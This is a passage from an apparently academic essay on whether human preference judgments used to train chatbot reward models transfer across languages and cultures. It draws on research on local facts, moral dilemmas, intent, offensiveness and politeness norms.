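A white lie told from kindness raises a different problem, because it may deceive the user. If a chatbot praises a user's dull talk, the user doesn't get the assessment they asked for. The experiments on modesty don't show how readers in different countries would judge such praise, and people who want bad news softened may still want the truth.

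### Four kinds of factual question

Even if every group wants accurate answers, a translated preference judgment may favor the wrong answer, depending on the kind of question.

| Kind of question | Example | Effect of translation on the preferred answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fact true everywhere | When did the Berlin Wall fall? | None |
| Fact that depends on place | What is the emergency number? | It may become wrong |
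| Contested history or religion | Who invented the radio? | Another community may reject it |
| How sure to sound | Should the answer begin "I think"? | The same words may express more or less doubt |

**Facts true everywhere** include local facts, such as the name of a folk instrument, which is the same whoever is asking. But far fewer people, and fewer chatbots, know these local facts. For *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from local exams, and separated widely documented facts about a region from facts found mainly in local sources. Four commercial models averaged 84% on the widely documented facts and 69% on the local ones when answering in the original language.

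On regional facts of both sorts, those four models scored 4 to 10 points higher in the original language than in English translation. Translation errors may explain some of that gap, but the gap is still a reason not to translate answers into English before checking them. For about 14% of these regional questions, the models as a group did no better than chance in either language. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares of such questions, so an automatic fact-checker would be least useful there.

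Some correct answers depend on place. An American annotator is right to prefer "call 911" to "call 112", but if that judgment is translated into German, it trains a reward model to favor the wrong number for Germany. American and German annotators share a preference for the number that works, but the label has to change.

The language of a question often doesn't reveal the place either, since French is an official language in 29 countries. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 such questions, about matters like the drinking age and the tax year. In languages other than English, the American answer was locally correct 26% of the time but appeared in 50% of replies. The models usually added it to a correct local answer, but in 6.5% of replies they gave it instead of the local answer. Models trained to follow instructions had a stronger American bias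 than the same models before that training. English-centered preference judgments could be one cause, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect.

A question that names its country can keep the same correct answer when it is translated. Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025) kept the American settings when they had questions about common misconceptions translated into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish for *Truth Knows No Language*. "In the US it's illegal to do what to a flag?" has the same answer in Basque, even if few Basque speakers would ask it. When the user has not named a place, *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) recommends asking for one or stating which country the answer assumes. The grading rules in *WildSEEK* (2026) penalize an answer that assumes American institutions without saying so. That rule could apply in any language, unlike a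 rule that favors answers giving "911" as the emergency number.

Romanou and colleagues put disputed historical events and religious positions in the same category as speed limits, because a national curriculum or institution can set the accepted answer. This works for exams but less well for preference judgments, because a Hungarian speaker in Romania may reject the answer in the Romanian syllabus.

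In *Same question, different history* (2026), Guey, Zhang and colleagues asked 11 chatbots in 12 languages about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries. The chatbots named Alexander Popov as a possible inventor of the radio in 85% of answers in Russian, but in only about half of those in other languages. Fewer than 5% of all answers presented one claimant as the undisputed inventor. These are chatbots' answers, so they don't show whether Russian and Italian readers would both choose a reply that credits both Popov and Marconi. A compromise also isn't necessarily neutral. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), which compares five language editions' accounts of Romanian history, rejects the idea that neutrality is a middle ground between two national myths.

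People rarely dispute every claim within a subject. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) found that chatbots gave nearly the same answers across languages about Ottoman rule and the Holocaust in Romania, but their answers in Hungarian differed from the rest on Transylvania's demography. Developers would therefore have to decide claim by claim which preference judgments survive translation.

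For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 English-French, 45 English-German and 45 English-Japanese bilinguals. Participants saw hard geography questions with the start of a chatbot's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The Japanese bilinguals relied more on both hedged and confident answers in Japanese than in English. French and German hedges had about the same effect as English ones.

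The same people answered in both languages, so differences between Japanese and American participants are unlikely to explain the result. Hedges are more common in Japanese, so each one probably signals less doubt. The softened correction "I think the Wall fell in 1989" might therefore sound more certain in Japanese than in English, and a translator might need a stronger hedge to convey the same doubt. This is again a difference in realization. Rathi and colleagues measured reliance, not preference, so their results don't show how much doubt readers of each language want to see.

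### Wanting the right answer and picking it

Annotators who value correctness can still choose the wrong answer when they can't tell which one is right. Suppose a group's weight on correctness in a Bradley–Terry model is 2, and two answers differ only in correctness. Annotators who always recognize the correct answer pick it 88% of the time. If they mistake which is correct in one pair out of five, they pick it only 73% of the time (0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12), and fitting the model to their choices gives a weight of about 1.

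Comparing ratios doesn't solve this, because the mistakes shrink only the weight on correctness. If the group's weight on softness is 0.5, the ratio of softness to correctness rises from 0.25 to about 0.5. Its members' lack of knowledge then makes the group seem to care twice as much about softness, relative to correctness, as it actually does.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* found that crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers' own checks found fewer. All the crowdworkers were native English speakers. The size of this bias may vary across languages if equivalent phrases convey different degrees of confidence.

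Readers can also prefer an answer because of citations that don't support it. On *Search Arena* (2025), where people compare chatbots that search the web, irrelevant citations raised an answer's chances of being preferred almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). People judging answers about scientific literature were more careful. Users of *SciArena* (2025) favored citations that supported the claim, and *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that human judges penalized citations that did not match the reference list. Even readers who find the correct answer may not accept it. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes crowdworkers who found a fact-checker's correct verdict on a statement and then changed their answer to fit their own opinion.

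Recruiting people with local knowledge helps. For *JuICE* (2026), a dataset of cultural errors in chatbot answers, the annotators were native speakers who had spent at least half their lives in the country concerned. They also checked possible errors flagged by two language models, in case they had missed any.

A developer can learn whether a low weight on correctness reflects ignorance or indifference by also asking annotators which answer they believe is correct, and using those beliefs in the regression instead of the verified facts. In the example above, the weight would return to 2. But people tend to find errors in answers they already dislike. The crowdworkers in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* rated answers to the wrong prompt as less factual, although the prompt should not have affected that rating. It is therefore safer to ask one group of local readers which answer is correct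 and another group which they prefer.

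## Where judgments of harm agree and where they part

The idea that people everywhere prefer to avoid harm combines several hypotheses, because two groups could agree on some judgments about harm and disagree on others. Suppose a man pours insecticide into a village well and several people fall ill. To judge him, people have to recognize that he injured someone and decide how serious this is compared with other wrongs. They also have to decide whether it matters that he thought the liquid was harmless or that the victims came from another village. If a neighbor then abuses him online, readers will decide whether the words are offensive.

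### Which acts count as wrong

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) provide the broadest evidence for a shared core. They searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies, chosen to represent the world's regions, for moral evaluations of seven kinds of behavior: helping kin, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property. They found 962 such evaluations in 3,460 paragraphs, and all but one were favorable. The exception concerned the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft as a display of dominance, although seven other paragraphs described them as approving of respect for property.

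The record is patchy. Curry and colleagues found evidence for an average of 4.4 of the seven behaviors per society. They found evidence for the fair division of resources in only nine societies, perhaps because anthropologists didn't write about it. Two of the researchers did the first coding. An independent coder who didn't know the hypothesis often disagreed with them about whether a paragraph contained a moral evaluation, but never about whether the evaluation was favorable.

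The study provides less direct evidence about harm than about cooperation, because its seven behaviors do not include refraining from hurting people. In a comment published with the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom suggests, as an intuition, that punching a stranger in the face would be wrong in any community, and that this rule may be more basic to morality than bravery or property.

Some of the behaviors that Curry and colleagues counted as cooperative also injure people. They classed avenging a relative's death as helping kin, and going to war to defend one's group as helping the group. Two societies could therefore approve of all seven behaviors and still disagree about whether a particular killing was wrong. Curry and colleagues couldn't measure from the descriptions how strongly people held each value, but they had the impression that some societies put revenge first and others group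 solidarity.

A little evidence suggests that people in different countries also rank offenses similarly. Curry and colleagues' supplement summarizes a study in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia. The study found a "general consensus" on how far to tolerate various antisocial acts, how much to punish them and how to rank them. However, it is decades old and covered only six countries.

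### When people accept a death to prevent others

Psychologists have more data on trolley problems, in which one person's death would save several others. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) presented three versions to 70,000 website visitors in ten languages. In each version, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone intervenes.

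| Version | What the intervention does | Average share who would intervene |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch | Diverts the trolley to a track where it kills one worker | 81% |
| Loop | Diverts it to a track where one worker's body stops it | 72% |
| Footbridge | Pushes a large man into its path | 51% |

The order was the same in all 42 countries, but the levels differed. People in China and Japan, for example, were much less willing to intervene than Americans. Awad and colleagues warn that these comparisons exaggerate the difference between East and West, because the United States is near the top of the Western range and China and Japan are near the bottom of the Eastern one. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of sacrifice in a community of small farmers in Nicaragua, so low acceptance isn't universal outside the rich West.

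This shared order doesn't guarantee that a preference judgment will survive translation. Annotators compare answers to one prompt, so they would choose between "push him" and "don't push him" rather than compare the footbridge with the switch. Since average support for pushing is 51% and countries vary substantially, the majority favors pushing in some countries and opposes it in others. For the switch, where the average is 81%, the same amount of variation is much less likely to change the majority's choice.

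Awad and colleagues also found that people were more willing to intervene in countries with high relational mobility, where people can easily make new friends and leave old ones. Across 23 countries, the correlations were between 0.56 and 0.67. They suggest that people who endorse a sacrifice seem less trustworthy, which does them more harm where friends are hard to replace. The risk of losing trust might change what people believe or only what they are willing to say. So far, researchers have shown this loss of trust only in Western societies.

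About a third of the participants were young, college-educated men, so the national percentages are not reliable estimates for whole populations. The common order is more reliable, since *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) reports that a separate study of 45 countries obtained broadly similar results. However, the paper argues that Awad and colleagues had no evidence for attributing this order to basic cognitive processes instead of cultural norms.

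### Whom to save

The trolley problems came from a side mode of the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars. In its main mode, a car's brakes fail and the visitor chooses which of two groups it should kill. The groups can differ in number, age, sex, fitness, social status and species, and in whether they are pedestrians and whether they are crossing legally. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analyzed almost 40 million of these choices in *The Moral Machine Experiment*. Because the website varied the features at random, they could estimate each one's effect separately, much as one would estimate the weights in a reward model. Worldwide, for example, visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones.

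They then grouped 130 countries by the pattern of these effects. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

| Preference | Strength worldwide | Difference between clusters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans over pets | Strong | Much weaker in the South |
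| Young over old | Strong | Much weaker in the East, stronger in the South |
| High status over low | Weaker | Much weaker in the East, stronger in the South |
| Women over men | Weak | Stronger in the South |
| Legal over illegal crossing | Moderate | About the same |
| Pedestrians over passengers | Weak | About the same |

The clusters differed mainly in how strong these preferences were. Their direction was very consistent, though not perfectly so, since visitors favored women in "nearly all" countries. Countries can differ even where the clusters' averages agree. For example, people in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of illegal crossing.

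The Moral Machine also provides unusually good evidence that these differences don't come from language. The same clusters appeared among visitors who never opened the written descriptions and used only the pictures. Spain fell in the Western cluster near Portugal, not with the Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America, so even a perfect Spanish translation would not have made choices in Mexico match those in Spain.

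### Whether intent matters

Most Americans would blame a man much less for poisoning a well if he believed the insecticide he put in it was harmless. Barrett and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested whether people elsewhere agree. They told people the same stories in eight small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers and herders, and in two Western ones, Los Angeles and the village of Storozhnitsa in Ukraine. Besides the poisoned well, the stories covered theft, battery and eating forbidden food. In the theft story, a man took someone else's bag from a market, either on purpose or because it looked like his own.

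Live Science's *Right or Wrong?* reports that, overall, people judged intentional acts about five times as severely as accidental ones. Intent mattered most in the two Western societies and least among the Hadza and the Himba in Africa and on the Fijian island of Yasawa. Cognition and Culture's *Cultural variation in the mitigation of moral judgments* reports that people on Yasawa judged the wrongs equally harshly whether or not they were intended. There is no sign that any society considered accidents worse than deliberate wrongs.

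Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, argue against concluding that some cultures ignore what people were thinking. They point out that in the same data, the effect of intent varied about as much between stories as between societies. Every society also accepted some excuses for hitting a man, such as self-defense. In another experiment they describe, drawing people's attention to a character's thoughts changed the judgments of indigenous Fijians on Yasawa more than those of Indo-Fijians or North Americans. People on Yasawa can evidently take thoughts into account, even if they don't usually do so when judging such stories.

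In Madagascar, whether intent matters depends on the type of wrong. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe a belief that incest brings disaster on a whole community even if the couple didn't know they were related. But Barrett and Saxe note that when someone accidentally kills a neighbor's chicken, the same people expect only an apology and restitution. If the killing was deliberate, they expect a village assembly and punitive damages. Homicide may be another special case. Of 38 societies with relevant historical records, 16 had some rule that imposed the same penalty for accidental and deliberate harm, usually for a death. Barrett and Saxe suggest that such rules are often meant to compensate the victims.

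I think Barrett and Saxe are right that a single "intent" weight for each culture would be a mistake, but the remaining differences could still affect preference judgments.

A user might confess to making a relative ill by giving her the wrong medicine. One reply stresses that it was an accident, and another stresses making amends to the family. Readers in two countries might rank these replies differently even though they agree that the relative was harmed.

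### Whose harm counts

People also care more about some victims than others. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that adults in five small-scale and two large-scale societies generally condemned a wrong less if it had happened long ago or far away, or if local authorities approved of it. Curry and colleagues likewise counted not stealing "from your group at least" as respect for property.

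If people everywhere are most concerned about nearby victims, their preferences will vary by place because the nearby victims differ. For example, if two replies about a massacre differ in how much space they give to the dead, annotators whose grandparents lived where it happened may choose differently from annotators on another continent.

### Which words offend

For judgments of text, the most useful study is *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024). *D3CODE* recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, to rate 4,554 social media comments from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from each region rated each comment. Half the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the others relied on their own.

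All the comments were in English, and all the participants said they read English well. Differences between regions therefore can't come from translation, though participants may have understood the English differently. The design also leaves out people who don't read English and insults that exist only in other languages.

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), an earlier analysis of the same data, gives the regional averages. On a scale from 0 to 4, they ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and the Sinosphere (China and several of its neighbors) to 1.13 in Latin America and 1.19 in the Arab countries. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. Providing a definition reduced the differences but didn't remove them. Differences between individuals accounted for far more of the variance (39.5%) than country (2.9%) or region (0.7%).

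A change in the order of the comments matters more than a higher average, which may only reflect greater overall severity that cancels out in pairwise comparisons. In D3CODE, most raters from the Arab countries found a comment that complained about transgender athletes and blamed feminism offensive, but most from the Indian region did not. Another comment accused Christian supporters of Donald Trump of defending a child predator, and most raters from the Indian region found it offensive while most from the Arab countries did not. A general difference in severity can't produce this reversal, but chance can, since two of three raters may have been enough to decide a region's verdict on a comment.

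Across the comments, regions disagreed most about those that mentioned social groups, including Christians, Jews, Muslims, and gay and transgender people. The standard deviation of the regions' majority verdicts averaged 0.47 for these comments (an even split gives about 0.5). The average was 0.41 for comments drawn more generally and 0.31 for comments that expressed moral sentiments. Davani and colleagues chose many comments that earlier raters had disagreed about, so these figures overstate how much regions would disagree about ordinary text.

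The 2023 analysis links these differences to moral values. Participants filled in a questionnaire about six moral concerns, and two of these, care (avoiding damage to others) and purity (avoiding contamination and degradation), statistically explained part of the variation between regions. People who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, compared with 0.05 points for purity.

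Response styles could account for some of this link. The questionnaire asks people how far they agree with moral statements, and the group that agreed most with all six kinds came mainly from the Indian region, sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab countries. If this group tends to choose high numbers on any scale, its offensiveness ratings would be higher too.

### Global and local harm

Comments about social groups are divisive partly because readers need to know the groups' history to judge them. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) distinguish global harm, which people recognize as harmful everywhere, from local harm, which takes cultural or historical knowledge to understand fully. They paid native speakers of eight languages to write roughly 900 harmful prompts per language and label each one global or local.

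Their example of global harm is a Spanish request for help with suicide using laundry detergent. Their example of local harm is a question in Filipino about why the Badjao shouldn't be educated. The Badjao are an indigenous people whom the Philippine education system has left out. A foreign reader may see that the question is prejudiced without knowing that the exclusion it defends is real.

The writers labeled 34% of the prompts local, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. These percentages describe what the writers came up with, not how common each kind of harm is. The label "global" is a native speaker's guess about what the rest of the world would recognize. Testing that guess would require showing the translated prompts to people in the other countries.

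Aakanksha and colleagues used the prompts to train a small language model with 8 billion parameters. Training on local harms alone reduced its harmful answers to global prompts by 78%, compared with 66% for training on global harms alone. This suggests that the model learned something common to both kinds of harm. However, the measurements relied on another language model, GPT-4, which missed many answers that native speakers considered harmful. In a sample of the untrained model's answers, native speakers judged 57% harmful, while GPT-4 classified 31% as harmful. For one of the trained models, the figures were 31% and 14%. GPT-4 and the native speakers still ranked the four models they checked in the same order.

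### Do chatbots judge as their users do?

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human annotators, so it matters whether a model asked in Hindi judges as Hindi speakers do. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) converted the Moral Machine's dilemmas into text and translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate to create MultiTP. In one illustration, models had to choose between saving a boy and saving an elderly man. The answers in German and Swahili were to save the boy, and the answer in Chinese was to save the man.

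For each of 19 models, Jin and colleagues calculated how often it spared humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of higher over lower status. They compared these six shares with those of Moral Machine visitors in countries where people speak the language. The misalignment score is the distance between the two sets of shares:

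misalignment = √((p₁ − h₁)² + … + (p₆ − h₆)²),

where p is the model's share and h is the human share. It runs from 0 to about 2.45. Only three models, all versions of Meta's Llama 3, scored below 0.6.

A model's score rises both when it chooses the side most people reject and when it chooses the majority's side more consistently than people do. If 75% of people favor one side on each of the six features, a model that always chooses that side still scores √(6 × 0.25²), or 0.61. Jin and colleagues found that the worst-scoring model, GPT-4o mini, tended toward all-or-nothing choices. The high scores therefore don't show that the models mostly favor the side that most people reject.

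Most models were no further from human choices in languages with few speakers than in widely spoken ones. Newer work finds a much larger gap between languages. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models, including the more recent Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, in six languages. One dataset contains moral judgments collected from native speakers of each language, so translation can't explain the results. On a score where 1 is a perfect match with the native majority, the models averaged 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

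These results contradict each other less than they seem to. Hindi and Arabic have hundreds of millions of speakers, so a comparison by number of speakers would not detect that models do badly in them. The tasks also differ, because Jin and colleagues compared overall shares, which can match even when a model and people disagree about individual dilemmas, whereas Farid and colleagues checked each dilemma. Some of the gap could also come from the human judgments. If Hindi speakers disagree more with one another, their majority view is harder for any model to predict.

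Farid and colleagues also examined the reasons that one of the better models gave. In five of the six languages the reasons were mostly about consequences, while in Hindi they were more about duties. Across the models, moral values measured among speakers of each language corresponded only sparsely and inconsistently to the decisions. So when a model's verdict changes with the language, the change doesn't necessarily reflect the values of the people who speak it.

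### What a shared aversion to harm would predict

The human studies give much stronger evidence that people agree on whether harm counts against an act than on how much it counts. Most people in most places treat an injury as a reason against an act, but they differ in how much other considerations can outweigh it. A difference in weight alone can reverse the choice, as with softness in the Berlin Wall replies.

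Suppose readers give a full answer to a risky question 2 points more than a refusal for usefulness. One group subtracts 3 points for the risk, and another subtracts 1.5. Both groups dislike the risk, but the first prefers the refusal 73% of the time and the second prefers the full answer 62% of the time. The same reversal can happen within one language, as when visitors to Chatbot Arena voted against refusals.

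Suppose the two answers are equally useful and only one is risky. The first group chooses the safer answer 95% of the time and the second group 82%. A translated judgment would still match the majority in both groups, so judgments on pairs like this are the best candidates for reuse. Pairs in which the safer answer is less useful need new judgments from the people who will use the model.

Even the first kind of pair can fail if readers don't recognize the harm. Someone who has never heard of the Badjao may give little or no penalty to a reply that demeans them. As with factual errors, it helps to have one group of local readers mark the harm and another choose between the replies.

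Applying studies of human morality to chatbot replies is an extrapolation, because those studies asked about acts and accidents. A reply usually causes harm only if the user acts on it, so annotators also have to guess what the user intends. People who agree that poisoning a well is wrong can still disagree about whether a question about insecticide comes from a poisoner or a worried farmer.

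## Politeness and directness

Research on requests only partly supports the usual view that preferences about politeness depend on culture. In the languages linguists have compared most closely, speakers become less direct in much the same circumstances, but they differ in how direct they usually are and in which phrases they hear as polite. Most of this research records what people say when they want something, not what they like to be told, which is what preference judgments measure.

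### Face and the size of a threat

In 1978 Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson published what became the most influential theory of politeness. They found that speakers of English, Tamil and Tzeltal, a Mayan language, departed from plain, efficient speech in similar ways. They explained this with the concept of face, the image of oneself that one wants others to accept. They distinguished positive face, the wish to be liked and approved of, from negative face, the wish to act without interference.

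Many ordinary acts threaten face. Criticism threatens the hearer's positive face, and advice threatens their negative face because it presses them to do something. Correcting the date in someone's talk threatens both. In the softened reply about the Berlin Wall, "This reads well" protects the user's positive face and "You might want to" protects their negative face.

Brown and Levinson thought that speakers judge the size of a threat by adding up three things:

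threat = distance + power + imposition

Distance is how socially remote the speaker and hearer are, power is the hearer's power over the speaker, and imposition is how much the act demands by the standards of the culture. As the sum of the three rises, speakers move from speaking bluntly to showing friendliness, then deference, then hinting, and finally keeping quiet. *'Polite' and 'Impolite' Requests and Apologies in British English and Uruguayan Spanish* (Marquez Reiter, 1999) illustrates this with a request to close a window. "Please close the window" is enough if all three are small, but if all three are large, the speaker might remark on the cold and then ask whether the hearer would mind closing the window.

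The theory allows for cultural differences, because people in different places can rank the same act differently. According to research that Marquez Reiter reviews, Greeks don't regard a request to someone in their own circle as an imposition, since they see helping as a duty. Igbo speakers regard very few acts as impositions.

It is more doubtful that the three quantities simply add together. Holtgraves and Yang (1992) observed that when one of them is very high, the others matter less or not at all, so a person asking for an enormous favor is polite even to a close friend. A reward model that uses a weighted sum of features has the same weakness, because it can't give one feature less weight when another is very high. Baxter (1984) also found more politeness between people who were close, the opposite of what the formula predicts.

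### Whether Japanese politeness is a choice

Sachiko Ide and Yoshiko Matsumoto objected that Japanese speakers don't choose politeness as a strategy in this way. They have to pick a verb form that marks their relationship with the listener, even to say that today is Saturday. That sentence threatens nobody's face, so Matsumoto argued that the distinction between threatening and harmless acts can't explain the choice of verb form. Ide attributed it to *wakimae*, or discernment, a sense of one's place in a situation and of what convention requires. Both also doubted that negative face explains much in Japan, where they thought acceptance by the group mattered more than freedom from interference.

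Marquez Reiter replies that a speaker who uses the expected forms does so to stay on good terms with the group, so the choice still serves a purpose. O'Driscoll (1996) adds that how deliberate people are depends on the occasion. They plan how to ask for a week off or propose marriage, but not how to greet someone or borrow a pen. O'Driscoll keeps positive and negative face as universal needs for closeness and distance, and adds a third face whose content varies by culture.

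These defenses save the theory by making it vaguer. If staying on good terms with the group counts as a strategy, it is hard to think of a polite form that wouldn't count. Whoever is right, Ide and Matsumoto's objection matters in practice because a translator working into Japanese has to choose a level of formality that the English replies left open. If the translator uses the same level for both replies in a pair, the choice has little effect on the comparison. If the translator gives the blunt reply plain verb endings and the softened one polite endings, annotators will be judging differences in both directness and formality.

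### Counting direct requests

In the 1980s the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project set out to measure how directly people make requests in different languages. House and Kádár, in *Cross-Cultural Pragmatics*, credit it with the first systematic way of making such comparisons (House was one of the project's researchers). Participants filled in gaps in written dialogues, known as discourse-completion tasks. A task might describe a student whose flatmate has left the kitchen filthy, with a blank for what the student says.

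The researchers sorted the requests into nine categories, which they grouped into three levels of directness.

| Level | Example | How the hearer recognizes the request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | "I must ask you to clean the kitchen right now." | The wording states it |
| Conventionally indirect | "How about cleaning up the kitchen?" | The phrase is a standard way of asking |
| Hint | "You've been busy here, haven't you?" | The hearer has to work it out |

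Rose (1992) reports in *Method and scope in cross-cultural speech act research* that speakers of every language studied favored conventionally indirect requests and used hints least. The share of direct requests varied. In Australian English, 90% of requests were indirect, counting hints, and about 10% were direct, according to *Australian English Requests*, a summary by CARLA, a language-teaching center at the University of Minnesota. Australians were less direct than speakers of American English, Hebrew, Canadian French and Argentinian Spanish, although CARLA warns that this doesn't make them more polite.

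The project covered only Western languages, and its Argentinian sample was small. The questionnaires also show what people think they would say, which may differ from what they actually say.

A deeper problem is that the scale relies heavily on grammatical form. House and Kádár compare the English "Can you open the window?" with a Chinese request that means "Help me open the window." The Chinese version is an imperative, so the scale would count it as direct, but it may sound no ruder to a Chinese listener than the question does to an English one. They caution that researchers must show that two such sentences are comparable before drawing conclusions from them. Speakers who make many direct requests may therefore still value softness, because they may soften their requests in ways the scale doesn't measure.

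### Why hints are not the most polite requests

Blum-Kulka (1987), in *Indirectness and Politeness in Requests*, found that Hebrew and English speakers distinguish politeness from indirectness. Participants rated requests on both qualities. They rated hints the most indirect, with averages of 7.1 in Hebrew and 6.4 in English, where a higher number means less direct. But they rated conventionally indirect requests the most polite, although the indirectness ratings for these were only 3.0 and 2.7. They considered direct requests impolite.

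Blum-Kulka explains this by the effort each form takes to understand. The hearer of a hint has to work out what the speaker wants. "Can you open the window?" looks indirect but takes almost no effort, because hearers already know what it means. The exact wording also matters. In an earlier experiment by Clark, people were more likely to ignore the literal question about ability when they heard "can you tell me" than when they heard "are you able to tell me".

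Context helps too. In another of Blum-Kulka's experiments, half the participants thought that "can you open the window", shown without any context, could be either a question or a request. When the sentence included "please", all of them took it as a request.

Israeli participants rated hints relatively low in politeness, which Blum-Kulka suggests may reflect cultural norms. Brown and Levinson had allowed for this, writing that honest disapproval threatens face less in a society with a norm of sincerity. Koreans even regard some direct requests as polite, such as statements of what the speaker wants.

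A reward model with a single weight on indirectness would misrepresent the Hebrew and English ratings, in which politeness rises with indirectness and then falls. It would do better with one feature for conventional softening and another for making the reader guess.

### British and Uruguayan requests

Marquez Reiter looked for the causes of differences in directness by having university students in England and Uruguay act out the same 12 situations. They included borrowing a book, asking for a loan and asking a colleague to cancel a holiday. The students had no script, so they could negotiate as they would in a real conversation. In most situations there were about 15 requests from each country, which Marquez Reiter classified with an adapted version of the project's scale. Adding up all 12 situations gives these shares:

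| | British English | Uruguayan Spanish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 4% | 13% |
| Conventionally indirect | 82% | 85% |
| Hints | 14% | 2% |

The British and Uruguayan groups used conventionally indirect requests about equally often, and differed mainly in how they made their other requests. When they wanted a friend to ask a stranger for directions, 63% of the Uruguayans and 27% of the British made a direct request. When they needed a loan, 7 of the 15 British students hinted, while all 16 Uruguayans used a conventionally indirect request.

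Marquez Reiter then tested whether distance, power and imposition predicted how direct the requests were. In both countries, requests were more direct between people who knew each other better, and the estimated effects were similar in size. Neither power nor imposition had a statistically significant effect. With only 12 situations to compare, even the effect of distance was borderline (p = 0.06 for the British and 0.07 for the Uruguayans). The study suggests that distance matters in both countries, but it can't rule out a moderate difference in how much. It also doesn't support the part of Brown and Levinson's formula that concerns imposition.

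In the measurement model, the two groups seem to have similar loadings on distance but different intercepts. Marquez Reiter suggests that the British see their friends as more distant than Uruguayans do. Another possible explanation is that an imperative between friends sounds less harsh in Uruguay. As with the Mexican and Spanish requests, deciding between these explanations would require politeness ratings from listeners.

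The Uruguayans were direct only by comparison with the British. *A contrastive study of conventional indirectness in Spanish* found that Uruguayans made more tentative requests than Spaniards. In both countries, people were more direct with those they knew well. A developer who collected politeness judgments in Madrid and applied them to all Spanish speakers would probably make the model too blunt for users in Montevideo.

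### One correction in Hebrew and Japanese

A translator might have to put this softened correction into Hebrew and Japanese: "You might want to check the date, as I think the Wall fell in 1989." In English, "you might want to" is a standard way of giving advice, and few readers would take it as a guess about what they want.

An almost literal Hebrew translation is grammatical and means "Perhaps you will want to check the date, because I think that the Wall fell in 1989." But this isn't the standard way to give advice in Hebrew, so the reader has to work out whether the writer has found a mistake, is unsure or is just making conversation. The translator has turned a conventionally indirect correction into something close to a hint, which may come across as evasive.

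A translator would be much less tempted to translate literally into Japanese, where it is odd to tell people what they might want. The translator would more naturally write "it may be better to check the date" and end the next sentence with *to omoimasu*, "I think". Both routinely soften statements in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues' experiment with bilinguals also suggests that a Japanese hedge signals less doubt than an English one. The reader would probably see an ordinary, courteous correction.

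If Israeli annotators then choose the blunt reply and Japanese annotators choose the softened one, Israelis will seem to value softness less. The developer should first replace the literal Hebrew with a standard phrase such as *kedai livdok*, "it's worth checking", and state the year without "I think". If the Israelis now choose the softened reply, the wording was the problem. If they still choose the blunt one, and other Hebrew speakers agree that the new wording is soft, it is more likely that they do value softness less.

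These readings are predictions from research on requests and hedges, so native speakers would have to check them. Proofreading and back-translation probably wouldn't reveal the problem with the literal Hebrew, which is grammatical.

### Norms about what to do

Chatbots also give advice about how to behave, and people may disagree with it however politely it is worded. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies. Participants rated how appropriate 15 behaviors, such as arguing, crying and flirting, would be in 10 situations, including a funeral, a job interview and a party.

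All the societies ranked these 150 combinations in a similar order, and the differences between societies were fairly small. People also agreed on what was wrong with a behavior. For example, they thought kissing in a job interview was vugar and laughing out loud in a library was inconsiderate. The researchers divided the societies into a more and a less individualistic half, according to whether people put care and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity. Across the 150 combinations, the two halves' ratings of vulgarity correlated at 0.96 and their ratings of inconsiderateness at 0.92.

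The remaining differences followed a pattern in which more individualistic societies were more permissive overall but relatively stricter about inconsiderate behavior. The researchers advise caution in comparing societies on individualism because their scale for it did not reach full measurement invariance. The participants were also young, averaging 27 years old, and more than half were students.

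Norms also change over time. The researchers compared ratings of 12 of the behaviors in 22 societies with ratings from about 20 years earlier. Crying had become more acceptable in all 22, by an average of 0.56 points on a six-point scale, while arguing and flirting had become less acceptable in more than 80% of them. Preference judgments about such behavior may therefore go out of date even in the country where a developer collected them.

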